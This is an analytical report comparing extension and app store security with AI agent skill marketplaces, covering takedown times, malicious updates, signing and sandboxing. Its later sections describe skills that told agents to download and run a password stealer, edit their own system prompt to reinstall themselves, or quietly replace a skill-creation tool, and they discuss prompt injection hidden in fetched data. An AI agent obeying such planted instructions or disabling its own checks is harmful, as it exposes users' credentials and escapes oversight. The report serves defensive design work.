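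A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a web browser, such as blocking advertisements or checking grammar. Outside developers make most of them. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026) reports that the store had nearly 200,000 in December 2025. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) notes that a typical user installs eight to twelve. An extension works in a browser where the user has already logged in to email and the bank, so it may be able to read and change those pages without knowing a password. A malicious skill may likewise be able to use the agent's accounts without knowing their passwords.

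Extensions are an imperfect comparison for skills. An extension has to declare which websites and browser functions it uses, while a skill often gets all the access the agent has. On the other hand, browsers install new versions of extensions automatically, so a publisher can quickly change the code on every user's machine, whereas a skill can stay the same until someone updates it.

### How long violators stayed listed

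Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024) provide the fullest record of extension removals in *Did I Vet You Before?*. They checked the Chrome Web Store every day from March 2020 to March 2024, collecting 366,617 extensions and the labels Google uses to record why an extension disappeared. By the end, 52% of the extensions had gone. Google had taken down 79% of those for malware or other violations, and developers had withdrawn the rest.

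That 79% may not hold for other periods. Chaudhry and colleagues used a different archive, which runs to March 2025, and found no published reason for 72% of removed extensions. They don't assume that developers withdrew those extensions. The four years that Moreno and colleagues studied include a purge of wallpaper extensions, which may explain part of the gap between the two studies.

Moreno and colleagues measured how long violators lasted by counting the days from the release of the violating version to its removal. Some suspected violators were still listed when the study ended, and excluding these would have made Google look faster at removing them than it was. The researchers therefore used survival analysis, which counts each of these as having lasted at least until the final day.

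| Google's label | Median time in the store |
|---|---|
| Malware | 282 days |
| Minor policy violation | 443 days |
| Policy violation | 743 days |
| All, including suspected violators still listed | 581 days |

Of the extensions that Google took down, it removed 4% within a week and 13% within a month. 59% lasted more than a year.

These figures are a little unfair to Google because they count from the day a version comes out, even if it broke no rule at the time. Thousands of the removed extensions were near-duplicate wallpaper extensions, which Google banned only in June 2021, so they spent part of their time in the store before the ban. Google also applied the malware label inconsistently, giving it to some wallpaper extensions while labelling others with almost the same code as minor violations. Two groups of wallpaper extensions account for 1,077 of the 5,647 malware labels, so the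 282-day figure covers both real spyware and extensions that may have been merely annoying.

*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) found that malicious extensions were removed an average of 380 days after their last update. This is a minimum for how long the harmful code was available, because it may have been there before that update. One extension, TeleApp, lasted eight and a half years. The 10,426 malicious extensions in the study had 280 million users in total, counting a person once for each extension they had.

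User ratings did not help identify malicious extensions. Just over half of the malicious extensions had no ratings, and the rest had a median score of 4.997 out of 5, almost the same as harmless ones. People rate what they can see, so an extension that translates well can get high ratings even if it steals browsing history.

### Copies of things already removed

Moreno and colleagues also looked for violators that Google had missed. They grouped extensions that had similar settings files and called similar browser functions. If Google had taken down one member of a group, they treated the others as likely violators. This method flagged 100,957 extensions. Google had already removed 72% of them, developers had withdrawn 11%, and the other 17,021 were still listed.

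About 86% of the suspect extensions appeared after Google had first taken down an extension in the same group, so it kept accepting close copies of extensions it had already removed.

The figure of 17,021 is probably too high. When the researchers tested their method on 220 pairs of extensions, its precision was 85%. The 65 largest groups also contained about 2,400 extensions that were still listed, but the researchers found around 1,500 of those hard to classify as violations. These were old Chrome apps, kiosk displays, repackaged Android apps and joke programs that swap words on web pages.

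There is more direct evidence that Google wasn't comparing code. Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot extensions with an identical background script. Google removed one in January 2023, another in February and a third in March, although none of the three had changed in the meantime. A simple comparison of scripts after the first removal would have led a reviewer to the other eight.

Google was also slow to act against publishers. Under its rules, repeated violations lead to suspension, but Moreno and colleagues counted 6,156 publishers with several removals, and 663 of them still had an extension in the store that was suspected of violating the rules. Hsu and colleagues found 30 developers who had each lost more than 100 extensions to malware removals. One of them, newtabexperience.com, had lost 1,041 and still had 434 listed.

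Other defenders rarely learned which extensions Google had identified as malware. Moreno and colleagues looked up the 5,647 malware-labelled extensions in VirusTotal and found that 95% were unknown to it, because nobody had submitted them for antivirus engines to scan. Of the 270 that VirusTotal had seen, at least one engine flagged 83. A marketplace that only looks up a file's hash there would therefore find no record of most of this malware. ClawHub avoids part of the problem by uploading files that VirusTotal hasn't seen.

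A malicious extension removed from one browser's store can remain available in another's. Chaudhry and colleagues found 11 malicious extensions that stayed in Microsoft's Edge store for an average of 551 days after Google removed the Chrome versions as malware. Some received updates during that time. In December 2025 the researchers reported seven extensions that were still malicious and available on Edge, and Microsoft confirmed and removed five of them within a day.

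### A patient publisher, a sale and a stolen account

A store can check an extension thoroughly when it is submitted and still end up distributing malware, because a harmless extension can later become malicious in at least three ways.

Some publishers wait before adding malicious code to an extension. In mid-2024, five extensions with 300,000 installs received an update that made them contact a server every hour and run whatever code it sent. The Hacker News (2025) reports that three of the five had operated legitimately for years, and that Google had featured and verified one of them, Clean Master. The new code recorded every website the user visited, and switched to harmless behaviour if someone opened the browser's developer tools to inspect it. Koi, the security company that audited ClawHub, traced the extensions to a group it calls ShadyPanda, which had been running extension schemes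 for seven years.

News reports and official notices, including ThaiCERT's *Warning for Chrome and Edge Users* (2025), give ShadyPanda's total as 4.3 million installs. About four million of those belong to five other extensions from the same publisher, which tracked browsing and searches on Edge, so the 300,000 figure better measures the reach of the mid-2024 update. One of the five, WeTab, had three million installs and was still available when Koi published its findings. The Hacker News cautions that the attackers may have inflated their install counts to look trustworthy.

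Other publishers sell their extensions. The developer of QuickLens, an extension for searching the screen with Google Lens, put it up for sale in October 2025, two days after publishing it. A new owner's address appeared on its store page on 1 February 2026, and an update reached its 7,000 users on 17 February (The Hacker News, 2026). The search feature still worked, but the extension now removed the security headers that websites send to keep foreign scripts out. Every five minutes it also requested code from a server, which it ran by attaching it to an invisible image. John Tuckner of Annex Security, who analysed QuickLens, points out that the harmful code never appeared in the extension's own files, so a reviewer would have seen only a function that creates images.

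That is true of the downloaded code, but the update did leave signs. The code that removed security headers was in the package, and eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Push ClickFix Malware* reports that the new version also had wider permissions. A request for more access from someone who has owned an extension for only two weeks seems a good reason to look closely. ShotBird, a screenshot extension from the same original developer, also changed hands and turned malicious. It was still in the store when The Hacker News published its report.

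Attackers can also take over an honest publisher's account. On 24 December 2024, an employee of Cyberhaven, a data-protection software company whose Chrome extension had over 400,000 users, fell for a phishing email. According to DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign* (2025), the attacker gained access by getting the employee to authorise a malicious third-party application. The attacker then published a new version of the extension through the company's store account.

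The malicious version of Cyberhaven's Chrome extension was active from 1:32 a.m. on 25 December to 2:50 a.m. on 26 December (UTC), just over 25 hours, according to WinCert's *Cyberhaven Chrome extension breached*. GBHackers' *Cyberhaven Hacked* reports that the company's security team noticed the problem at 11:54 p.m., more than 22 hours after the version became active, and removed the package within an hour. The code remained active for about two hours after the removal, presumably in browsers that had not yet received a clean version. Cyberhaven's chief executive, Ting (2024), said in *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it* that public reports pointed to a wider campaign. By early January, the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) put the total at 36 or more extensions with about 2.6 million users.

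All three updates came through the store's normal channel, so the browser accepted them. Stronger login rules might have protected Cyberhaven, and a fresh review after the change of owner might have stopped QuickLens. Neither would have stopped ShadyPanda, because its publisher had the right account and a clean record for those extensions. Catching it would have required checking the update itself.

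### What Chrome changed, and the evidence that it helped

Chrome's main technical response was to ban *remotely hosted code*, which is code that an extension downloads after installation. The ban is part of Manifest V3, a set of rules for extensions that Google announced in 2019 and has phased in since. Seetharam and colleagues explain that an extension must now include all its code in the package, where reviewers can read it. The browser itself enforces part of this rule by returning an error if an extension uses the function eval() to run text as code. Extensions may still download data, such as a weather forecast.

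It is hard to tell how much the ban has helped, since none of these studies compares similar extensions with and without it. Attackers did adapt. Excluding wallpaper extensions, Moreno and colleagues found that 40% of malware already used Manifest V3, a higher share than among other violators. Seetharam and colleagues screened 5,551 AI-themed extensions released between January and mid-September 2025 and found 154 malicious ones that nobody had reported. QuickLens was running remote code in February 2026, after the old rules were due to end.

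The ban still makes a reviewer's job easier. Under the old rules, a reviewer who found an extension downloading code had to work out what the code was for, and the server could send something different the next day. Now the reviewer can reject the extension just because it downloads code. To get around the rule, attackers need tricks like the invisible image, which reviewers can learn to look for.

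Since version 117, Chrome has also acted on extensions that people have already installed. It uses Google's removal labels to disable malware and show warnings about other extensions that Google has taken down. eSecurity Planet reports that Chrome automatically disabled QuickLens for affected users. Without such a step, removal from the store protects only people who have not yet installed the extension. ThaiCERT's *17 Malicious Browser Extensions Discovered, Over 840,000 Installations Linked to Data-Stealing Malware* told existing users that they were still at risk and should uninstall the extensions themselves, even though Google, Mozilla and Microsoft had all removed them from their stores.

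Disabling software remotely depends on accurate labels. If Google labels one wallpaper extension as malware and a nearly identical one as a minor violation, Chrome turns off the first and only warns about the second. Mislabelling a legitimate tool as malware could disable something people depend on. Moreno and colleagues examined 90 malware-labelled extensions that had at least 100,000 installs each and were missing from VirusTotal, and found no clear reason for the label on 29 of them. Google may have had information the researchers lacked. If it was wrong about all 29, the errors affected at least 2.9 million installations.

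Removal is not always permanent. Chaudhry and colleagues identified 104 extensions that returned to the Chrome store after being removed for malware. Three popular extensions from Urban VPN also came back after being removed for copying users' conversations with AI chatbots. Their developer had released harmless versions in January 2026, a few weeks after researchers exposed the copying. Reinstatement is reasonable if a publisher has fixed an honest mistake, but if the spying was deliberate, it means the same publisher can reach the same users with the next update.

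### Why skills are harder to cover with a ban on remote code

Chrome's rule depends on a distinction the browser can enforce between downloaded code, such as a script that takes actions, and downloaded data, such as a forecast shown on the screen. This distinction mostly disappears for an agent, because any text the model reads may affect what the agent does next.

Suppose a marketplace wanted a similar ban, and its reviewers met these three instructions in different skills:

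- "Download this script and run it." This is remote code in Chrome's sense, and a ban could cover it. But many honest skills install a helper program in just this way.
- "Read the latest guide at this address and follow it." No program code is involved, yet whoever controls the address controls the agent. An honest publisher might write the same line because an online service keeps changing and the old instructions would soon stop working.
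- "Look up today's prices at this address." The prices are data, until someone puts a sentence among them telling the agent to do something else.

The marketplace could forbid the first two in its rules. It would have to allow the third, because skills couldn't look anything up without it, but that leaves room for the prompt injections that the two bans were meant to prevent. There is also no equivalent of the eval() error. An agent program can refuse to run a downloaded script, but it can't guarantee that a web page won't influence a model that reads it.

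Money-radar, the skill that promoted banks through referral links, is a hard case for any such rule. Its product list and links were data in the ordinary sense, but together they determined what advice the user got.

A narrower rule, requiring skills to pin every downloaded script or instruction file by its hash, would be easier for a marketplace to enforce. It would prevent the invisible swap that QuickLens used, but there would be more releases to publish and check. The rule would still not cover live data, such as money-radar's list, unless the marketplace treated recommendations as instructions.

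### The Paperclip clones

In the summer of 2026, an attacker did with skills what ShadyPanda had done with extensions, but in days instead of years. The attacker used copies of the skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign from public records.

On 2 July, someone using the name karli-paperclip set up a GitHub organisation called getpaperclipai and copied the whole Paperclip project into it. The real organisation is paperclipai. By 5 July, the copied skills were on the marketplace skills.sh and gaining installs. Their files were still identical to the legitimate originals, so a scanner would have been correct to pass them.

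On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide to seven places in the project. The guide contained instructions for agents to download a program from a look-alike web address, run it and delete it. On a Mac or Linux machine, the program searched 127 locations for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets. The same day, the skills ranked eighth on the marketplace's trending list.

The skills' main files continued to describe ordinary work. An agent would open the setup guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip, and several of the skills pointed to the guide only through another skill. Someone who checked only the skill they were about to install could have found nothing wrong. The guide also claimed to be the only supported way to install Paperclip and steered agents away from the real package.

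Zenity Labs noticed the skills late on 1 August, while running a large batch through its own analysis. Vercel, which owns skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. The harmful instructions had been available for 22 days, and the install counters had passed 1.7 million. That figure is not a count of victims, because it combines installs of several related skills, includes installs from before 11 July, and may count the same person many times.

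The attacker was much less successful on PyPI. Outside researchers found a package with the same kind of password stealer less than two hours after it was uploaded on 13 July. They found a second package within an hour of its upload on 20 July. PyPI recorded downloads of the two packages until 26 July, so they may have remained a danger after they were found. Still, the attacker used the same servers on both platforms and was detected within hours on PyPI, compared with three weeks on the other.

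Part of the difference probably comes from how many people watch PyPI. Amazon's security scanner and an independent researcher, Kamil Mańkowski, reported the first package, and Mańkowski reported the second. The packages were also easier to catch because they were new and contained the password stealer itself, while the skills were already listed and contained only an instruction to fetch it.

### Checking updates, and finding problems sooner

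Koi concluded from the ShadyPanda case that marketplaces review extensions at submission and don't watch what happens after approval. This is too strong for Chrome, since Google removed tens of thousands of extensions long after publication, but it describes the Paperclip clones quite well. ClawHub's daily rescans could have caught the setup guide's download-and-run command if they covered every file in the folder.

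Automated rescanning takes little effort, but having people review every update would take a lot of work. The extensions that Moreno and colleagues collected had gone through 902,532 versions, about two and a half for each extension. A marketplace could reserve its reviewers for updates that come from a new owner, contact a new address or add a command to run. Attackers will try to avoid whatever criteria it picks. Chrome gives extra scrutiny to extensions that ask for access to every website, and Hsu and colleagues found malicious ones that instead listed Google's many national addresses one by one, possibly to avoid that review.

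A small change can also make a harmless extension malicious. In the same study, two extensions had identical code, but one was harmless because it lacked two permissions that the malicious one had. A reviewer who saw only an update adding those permissions would not have known that it activated malicious code. A review of an update should cover the whole package as it will run, not only the lines that changed.

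Comparing new skills with old ones should work well, because the attackers behind ClawHavoc and the brand-impersonating skills reused so much of their own text. Snyk reports that after ClawHub removed one malicious skill on 3 February, a variant called clawdhub1 was soon active and had nearly 100 installs. A comparison with removed skills might have caught the variant. Checking new skills against legitimate ones as well could have drawn attention to the Paperclip clones while they were still clean, since an unknown account was offering exact copies of another project's work. People often copy open-source projects for good reasons, so a match should lead to a check of who the publisher is, not an automatic block.

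Takedown times differ enormously, partly because the studies start counting at different points:

| What stayed available | How long | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| 11 malicious extensions on Edge, Chaudhry and colleagues | 551 days on average | Removal of the Chrome version |
| Malicious Chrome extensions, Hsu and colleagues | At least 380 days on average | Last update |
| Chrome extensions labelled malware, Moreno and colleagues | 282 days (median) | Release of the violating version |
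| Paperclip clones, Zenity Labs | 22 days | First harmful instructions in the skills |
| Cyberhaven's extension, WinCert | 25 hours | Release of the malicious version |

In the cases where the timing is known in detail, nearly all the delay came before anyone noticed the problem. Once someone did, Cyberhaven took an hour to act, Vercel and Microsoft half a day, and the Edge store a day. After researchers reported the 157 malicious skills confirmed in early 2026, the marketplaces removed 93.6% of them within 30 days. Finding bad software earlier would therefore usually save more time than handling reports faster. Discovery could come weeks or months sooner if more outside researchers examined skills and marketplaces told one another what they had removed.

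Even a quick takedown comes too late for some users. An extension that records browsing does more damage the longer it runs, so removing it after a month still prevents most of the spying it would have done in a year. A skill that steals passwords may need to run only once. Removing it after that protects future users, but anyone who has already run it has to change every password and key it could reach.

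### Removing a skill from an index and from a machine

Google controls a Chrome extension's listing, its download and, through the browser, the installed copy, whereas removing a skill can involve several organisations. Removing the Paperclip clones required Vercel to delete the listing and GitHub to delete the project, and Zenity Labs warns that copies of the instructions may remain in other projects, on other indexes and on users' machines. After an earlier takedown, Trend Micro found that malicious skills removed from ClawHub were still in its GitHub repository and on SkillsMP and skills.sh.

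Nobody switched off the clones that people had already installed. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* explains that those users are not safe until they delete the skills themselves. They first have to hear about the problem, and someone who installed a dozen skills months ago may not remember the names.

Deleting the folder may not be enough either. Zenity (2026) describes a skill that tells the agent to edit its own system prompt so that the agent will reinstall the skill if someone deletes it. Another skill replaced the tool Claude uses to create skills, without telling the user. Clean-up therefore has to cover the agent's settings as well as any programs the skill downloaded. Zenity Labs advises treating the whole machine as compromised if the malicious program ran.

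An agent program could use Chrome's method. At startup it would download a list of removed skills, compare their hashes with those of the installed skills, and refuse to load any that matched. ClawHub already computes a hash for every skill, which is much of the work. Changing one character in a skill changes its hash, so the list would also need publishers' names and a way to recognise close copies. It would also need an appeals process for legitimate skills listed by mistake.

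Someone would also have to run the list, and the agent programs would have to enforce it. Google can do both for Chrome because it owns the store and the browser. A skill may be listed in one company's index, stored in another's repository and run in an open-source agent program that its user can edit. Most people would probably leave the check switched on, but an operator who didn't want it could remove it.

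## App stores, where one company controls review, signing and the operating system

A phone's owner can't easily remove a check. Apple makes the iPhone's operating system and runs its main store. Google runs Google Play and sets the terms for certified Android devices, which come with its apps. Each company can vet developers, review their apps, decide whether a phone will run them and disable them later.

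### Seven layers and one bad calculator

Suppose a criminal wants to publish a calculator app that steals banking passwords. Seven layers of control stand in the way:

1. *Developer identity.* The criminal needs a developer account, which usually means paying a fee and proving who they are. Even if the name is false, the store can close the account and remove everything it published.
2. *Review.* Software examines each app before publication, with people checking some of the results. Google reports that it runs over 10,000 safety checks on every app.
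3. *Mandatory signing.* The phone refuses unsigned apps, and Android accepts an update only if it carries the same key as the installed version. The criminal therefore can't replace a real bank's app with a fake update.
4. *Sandbox.* If the calculator passes review, it still can't read the bank app's files.
5. *Permissions.* To read text messages, where banks send login codes, it has to ask the user. Many people agree without much thought.
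6. *On-device scanning.* Google Play Protect, which is built into certified Android devices, checks installed apps from every source. It can catch an app that looked harmless when Google reviewed it.
7. *Remote disable.* This is a platform's power to switch off software already installed on users' devices. Once Google or Apple identifies the calculator, it can stop the app on every phone that has it.

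The later layers matter most when an earlier one fails. In March 2011, apps carrying malware called DroidDream got into Google's store and used flaws in Android to break out of the sandbox. Google removed the apps from the store, remotely deleted them from people's phones and sent out a program to undo the damage.

Some attacks pass several layers at once. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, found malware called Necro on over 680,000 of the 12 million Android devices they studied. CamScanner, a popular document scanner on Google Play, was one of the apps that had carried it. Its developers blamed another company's advertising library. Identity checks and signing did not stop the malware because a genuine developer had signed the app, and review had missed the library, so only the controls on the phone were left.

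### What Apple and Google count

Both companies publish yearly figures on what they stop. Apple's figures are in *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026).

| | Apple, 2025 | Google, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | Over 9.1 million | Not given |
| Stopped before publication | Over 2 million submissions | Over 1.75 million apps |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,000 | Over 80,000 |
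| Developer enrolments refused | Over 138,000 | Not given |
| Installs blocked from outside the store | 2.9 million attempts to install or open an app, in one month of 2026 | 266 million attempts |

These numbers show how much work the companies do, but not how effective it is. Calculating a store's recall requires the number of bad apps it missed, which nobody knows. Google would have reported the same figure for 2025 whether it missed 10,000 bad apps, for a recall of over 99%, or 1.75 million, for a recall of 50%.

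Trends in these counts are also hard to interpret. Google blocked 2.28 million apps in 2023, 2.36 million in 2024 and 1.75 million in 2025, according to heise online's *Google*. Over the same period, the number of developer accounts it banned fell from 333,000 to 158,000 and then to just over 80,000, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*. Google says its defences are discouraging attackers, which may be true, but the count would also fall if Google had started to miss more. The number of fraudulent customer accounts that Apple blocked rose from 711 million to 1.1 billion, according to heise online's *Apple on App Store fraud numbers*, and Apple presents this increase as a success too.

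Apple's rejection total also covers much more than malware, including over 443,000 submissions with privacy violations and over 371,000 that were copies, spam or otherwise misleading. The same app can count twice if Apple rejects it again after the developer resubmits it.

Apple's most informative figure is the nearly 59,000 apps it removed in 2025 that had passed review as something ordinary, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and were then changed to commit financial fraud. At least that many such apps therefore got through review, but Apple doesn't say how long they were available or how many people installed them. Outside experts could produce a better measure by examining a random sample of the apps a store had accepted.

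### What reached people's phones

Kotzias and colleagues came closer to measuring this by studying phones instead of stores, using records from a security company's customers between June and September 2019. They called an app *unwanted* if at least four antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it, a definition that covers aggressive advertising software as well as malware. The records usually showed which program had installed each app.

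| Source of the app | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Share of the source's app files that were unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Backups and phone transfers | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Package installers, mostly used by hand | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Software preinstalled by manufacturers and carriers | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
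| Web browsers | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 3.8% |

Google Play had one of the lowest rates of unwanted apps, yet it supplied two-thirds of them because people got nearly all their apps there. Kotzias and colleagues call other stores five times riskier, but that figure counts each app file once, however many people installed it. When every install is counted, relative to their share of all installs, other stores delivered about 2.4 times as many unwanted apps as Google Play, and package installers about 19 times as many.

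The rate for preinstalled software is also about 19 times the Google Play rate. The phone's layers offer little protection against this software because the companies responsible for it build or sell the phone. Their software often has system privileges that let it install other apps without asking, and an ordinary user can't uninstall it.

Android puts ordinary apps in the same kind of sandbox wherever they come from, so the sandbox can't explain why Google Play did better than other stores. Review is a likely reason, since Google Play's rate was among the lowest even though attackers have more to gain from getting into it than into any other store. But the stores also serve different people. Amazon's store had a rate of 0.7% and Huawei's 11.7%, and many Huawei users live in China, where Google Play isn't available. Some of Huawei's rate may be false alarms, because antivirus engines often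 flag jiagu, a Chinese tool for disguising an app's code that honest developers may use too. People who install apps by hand may also want apps that antivirus companies object to. This study could not isolate the effect of review, which would require comparing similar users choosing among similar apps.

The study recorded whether devices had unwanted apps but not what people lost to them, so it can't show how well the sandbox limited what those apps did after installation. At least 18.3% of the devices had an unwanted app during the four months. An earlier study of Windows computers at a large company found 15% over a similar period, so the phone system apparently didn't make such encounters rarer. Serious attacks were uncommon. About 31,000 of the 12 million devices had ransomware, which locks a victim's files or device until they pay, and about 30,000 had malware aimed at bank accounts.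 The sandbox may be part of the reason, but antivirus labels often fail to identify banking malware, so the true number of devices with it could be higher.

Google reports a much larger gap between sources, with malware 90 times more common in apps from outside Google Play than in the store, according to a daily.dev summary of a 2026 Google post. Google's number is newer, but Google decides what counts as malware and removes whatever it recognises from its own store. A malicious app that it failed to recognise would stay in the store without raising the store's measured rate. Such failures still happen. *Your App Store Won't Save You* (Jerry, 2026), a post on a personal security blog, reports that malware called NoVoice infected 2.3 million devices through Google Play.

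### Notarization on the Mac

Desktop computers have a looser version of this system. A Mac or a Windows PC can run programs from anywhere, and many of those programs get most of the access the user has. Apple runs a store for the Mac, but developers can bypass it by having their software *notarized*:

1. The developer joins Apple's developer programme, normally for $99 a year, and signs the program with a certificate that Apple issues.
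2. The developer uploads the program. Apple's automatic service scans it for malware and signing errors, usually within minutes. Nobody judges whether the program is useful or honest.
3. Apple issues a "ticket", which the developer can attach to the program.
4. When a user first opens the downloaded program, a part of macOS called Gatekeeper looks for the signature and the ticket. If they are missing, it refuses to open the program, although the user can override this in the settings.
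5. If Apple later finds that the program is malicious, it can revoke the ticket, and Macs will then refuse to run it.

The scan can miss malicious software. In August 2020, security researchers found that Apple had notarized Shlayer, a common family of adware. Apple revoked the approval, and within days the attackers had new notarized copies.

Notarization does even less for skills. The ClawHavoc skills told Mac users to paste a command into the Terminal. Gatekeeper checks files that carry a mark browsers add to downloads, but files fetched by a Terminal command usually don't carry it. A SKILL.md file is only text, so there is nothing in it to notarize. Even a Python script runs inside the Python program, which the Mac already trusts.

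### Android's developer verification

Android has long allowed *sideloading*, which means installing apps from outside an official store. Google is now requiring developers to prove their identity and register their apps, wherever they distribute them. Otherwise, certified phones won't install those apps in the normal way.

Google (2025) planned to apply Android developer verification to every app installed in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand from September 2026. The rule that took effect on 30 September began with only seven participating stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store (Forsythe, 2026, *Android developer verification*). It will go worldwide from January 2027, starting with the same seven stores and extending over several months to every other source, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026). Google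 says that registered apps already make up over 99% of Android installs.

Students and hobbyists can get a free account without showing government ID, but can share their apps with only 50 devices. Users can also install unregistered apps through what Google calls the advanced flow, which *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) describes. The user turns on a developer setting, confirms their identity, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. They can then allow unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely. Users who install apps from a connected computer with Android's debugging tool don't have to wait.

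The delay is meant to stop scammers who keep a victim on the phone and talk them through installing malware. For the same reason, Google no longer lets people turn off Play Protect during a call. In an Android Authority poll, 82% of respondents called the process overkill or said it made Android less open, though people who answer polls on an Android site are not typical phone owners.

The fiercest opposition, partly on practical grounds, comes from F-Droid, a store for free and open-source Android apps. F-Droid builds many of its apps from public source code and signs them itself, so their signatures differ from the developers' own. Google's plan recognises only one signature per app, according to daily.dev's *F-Droid says Google’s Android developer verification plan is an ‘existential’ threat*. F-Droid says it can't claim apps on behalf of the people who wrote them or force volunteers to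 register, heise online's *F-Droid* reports. Google has since published a guide to registering apps from open-source collections, but someone still has to register each one.

F-Droid's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Malware* also disputes the security benefit, arguing that verification can't stop a new attacker and only slows down one whom Google has already caught, who must create or buy another account. That is largely right, but F-Droid is too quick to treat repeat offenders as a minor problem. On both ClawHub and the Chrome Web Store, a few publishers were responsible for many of the malicious items. Making new accounts harder to get would hurt attackers like these, but it would not stop all of them. Kotzias and colleagues found one maker of unwanted apps using many Google Play accounts, and Google banned over 80,000 accounts in 2025, even though it was already verifying the store's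 developers.

F-Droid also objects that Google's terms let it cut off a developer who distributes "malware" without defining the word. Google Play already bans ad blockers, which threaten Google's main business, and F-Droid fears that Google could call them malware and block them everywhere. The campaign Keep Android Open adds that the advanced flow depends on Google Play Services, software that Google can change without updating the operating system. Google could therefore narrow or remove the exception without the phone owner's consent.

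### What competition law allows

Regulators have to separate app store rules that protect users from those that protect the store's income, though one rule often does both. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Apple and Google to let people install other companies' apps and app stores. It also allows the two companies to take measures to protect the device that are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and that they can justify.

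Apple opened iPhones in the EU to other stores in March 2024, but it still notarizes every app they carry. This check is stricter than notarization on the Mac because it includes human review. It is narrower than App Store review and doesn't cover matters of taste. In 2025 Apple notarized an app for browsing pornography, which its own store would have rejected, and publicly objected to having to do so. The European Commission has acted against restrictions that have little to do with security, fining Apple €500 million in April 2025 for limiting how developers could tell customers about cheaper offers outside the App Store.

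Android's verification is harder to judge. Google can argue that scanning catches a malicious app only after someone has made it, while identity checks make it harder for that person to start again. Opponents can answer that Play Protect already scans apps from every source, so Google doesn't strictly need the names of developers who never use its store. The digital-rights group EFF points out that Google announced the plan while fighting a US court order to stop punishing developers who use competing stores, and warns that registration could help Google keep its monopoly.

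### Which layers an agent could have

An open-source agent on an ordinary computer could have a version of every layer, but different organisations would have to run them.

| Layer | Who could run it for skills | What a user who edits the agent program can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer identity and review | The marketplace | Install skills from somewhere else |
| Mandatory signing | The marketplace signs and the agent program checks | Remove the check |
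| Sandbox | The operating system, at the agent program's request | Remove the request, unless an administrator imposes the sandbox |
| Permissions | The agent program for each skill; the operating system for the agent as a whole | Remove the first; change the second with administrator rights |
| On-device scanning | An antivirus company or the maker of the operating system | Usually switch it off with administrator rights |
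| Remote disable | The marketplace publishes a list and the agent program obeys it | Ignore the list |

The biggest technical difference is that a phone treats each app as a separate program, while a computer treats an agent with 20 skills as one program. If the user lets the agent read the Documents folder for one skill, the other 19 can read it as well. The phone approach would work for skills only if the agent program gave each one its own sandbox and permissions. Even then, text from one skill could influence the model while it was using another skill's access.

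Review at this scale is possible with enough money. Apple received 9.1 million submissions in 2025, or about 25,000 a day, more than ClawHub's thousands. But Apple can pay its reviewers out of developer fees and a commission that has long reached 30% on many sales, while OpenClaw's non-profit foundation has no comparable income. A marketplace could charge publishers, but few people would pay $99 a year to share a free page of instructions.

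Apple or Microsoft could run the system instead, by approving only agent programs that enforce signatures and removal lists. This would be fairly effective for people who install the official version and leave the settings alone. It would also give one company power over what people's agents may do. The company might have commercial reasons to refuse a skill that blocked advertisements, cancelled subscriptions or moved a customer's files to a competitor. Governments would also have a single company to pressure. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed a voting guide app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny as a parliamentary election began. Android users could still install the app from elsewhere, but ordinary iPhone users who didn't already have it could not.

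F-Droid supports a less centralised arrangement, in which users choose which reviewers to trust. An agent program could come with one reviewer's list switched on and let the user add or replace others. A hospital might choose a strict reviewer, and a programmer a permissive one. But an attacker would need to get past only the most careless reviewer, and then persuade people to add that reviewer's list. Reviewers might differ greatly, as Amazon's and Huawei's stores do. Still, this arrangement would give willing users much of the phone system's protection and let them leave a reviewer who abused its position.

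The agent must not be able to switch off the checks, no matter who runs them. The danger on Android is that a scammer talks the user through the settings, but on a computer a malicious skill could include instructions for the agent to edit the settings file. Android's restart and waiting period would not be enough if the agent could restart the machine and wait until the next day. Switching off the checks needs to require something the agent doesn't have, such as an administrator password that the user types in.

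An operator who does not want these checks can delete them. A Mac will run a program without notarization if its owner built it on that machine. To prevent this, the computer would have to refuse all unapproved code, including short scripts, because a basic agent program can be a short script. Programmers, scientists and students could then no longer run their own work, and a criminal could avoid the restriction by buying a different computer.

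Phones have a partial safeguard against owners who modify their devices. An Android app can use Google's Play Integrity service to check whether the app and the phone are genuine, and apps make over 20 billion of these checks a day. The owner can still change the phone's software, but a bank's server, which the owner doesn't control, can then refuse the login.

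## Sandboxes and permissions on the user's machine

Signing, scanning and review are meant to keep bad skills away from the agent. A sandbox limits the damage when one gets through. It works whether or not the skill has been identified as malicious, so it can also contain a new attack or an agent that has misread its instructions. Phones sandbox every app automatically, but on a computer the user often has to set up a sandbox for the agent.

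*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a study of sandboxes for coding agents on the Mac, distinguishes two boundaries. The boundary between the agent and the rest of the computer protects the user's other files and programs. The boundary between the agent and the internet stops the agent from sending away the files it works with, and protects outsiders from an agent that has turned hostile. A sandbox can be strong at one boundary and weak at the other. Prasakis's own sandbox, also called SideKernel, protects the rest of the computer with a virtual machine but controls internet traffic crudely. A switch cuts off everything except Claude, so if the agent needs one other website, the user has to turn the switch off and let the agent reach all of them.

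### From a separate account to a separate computer

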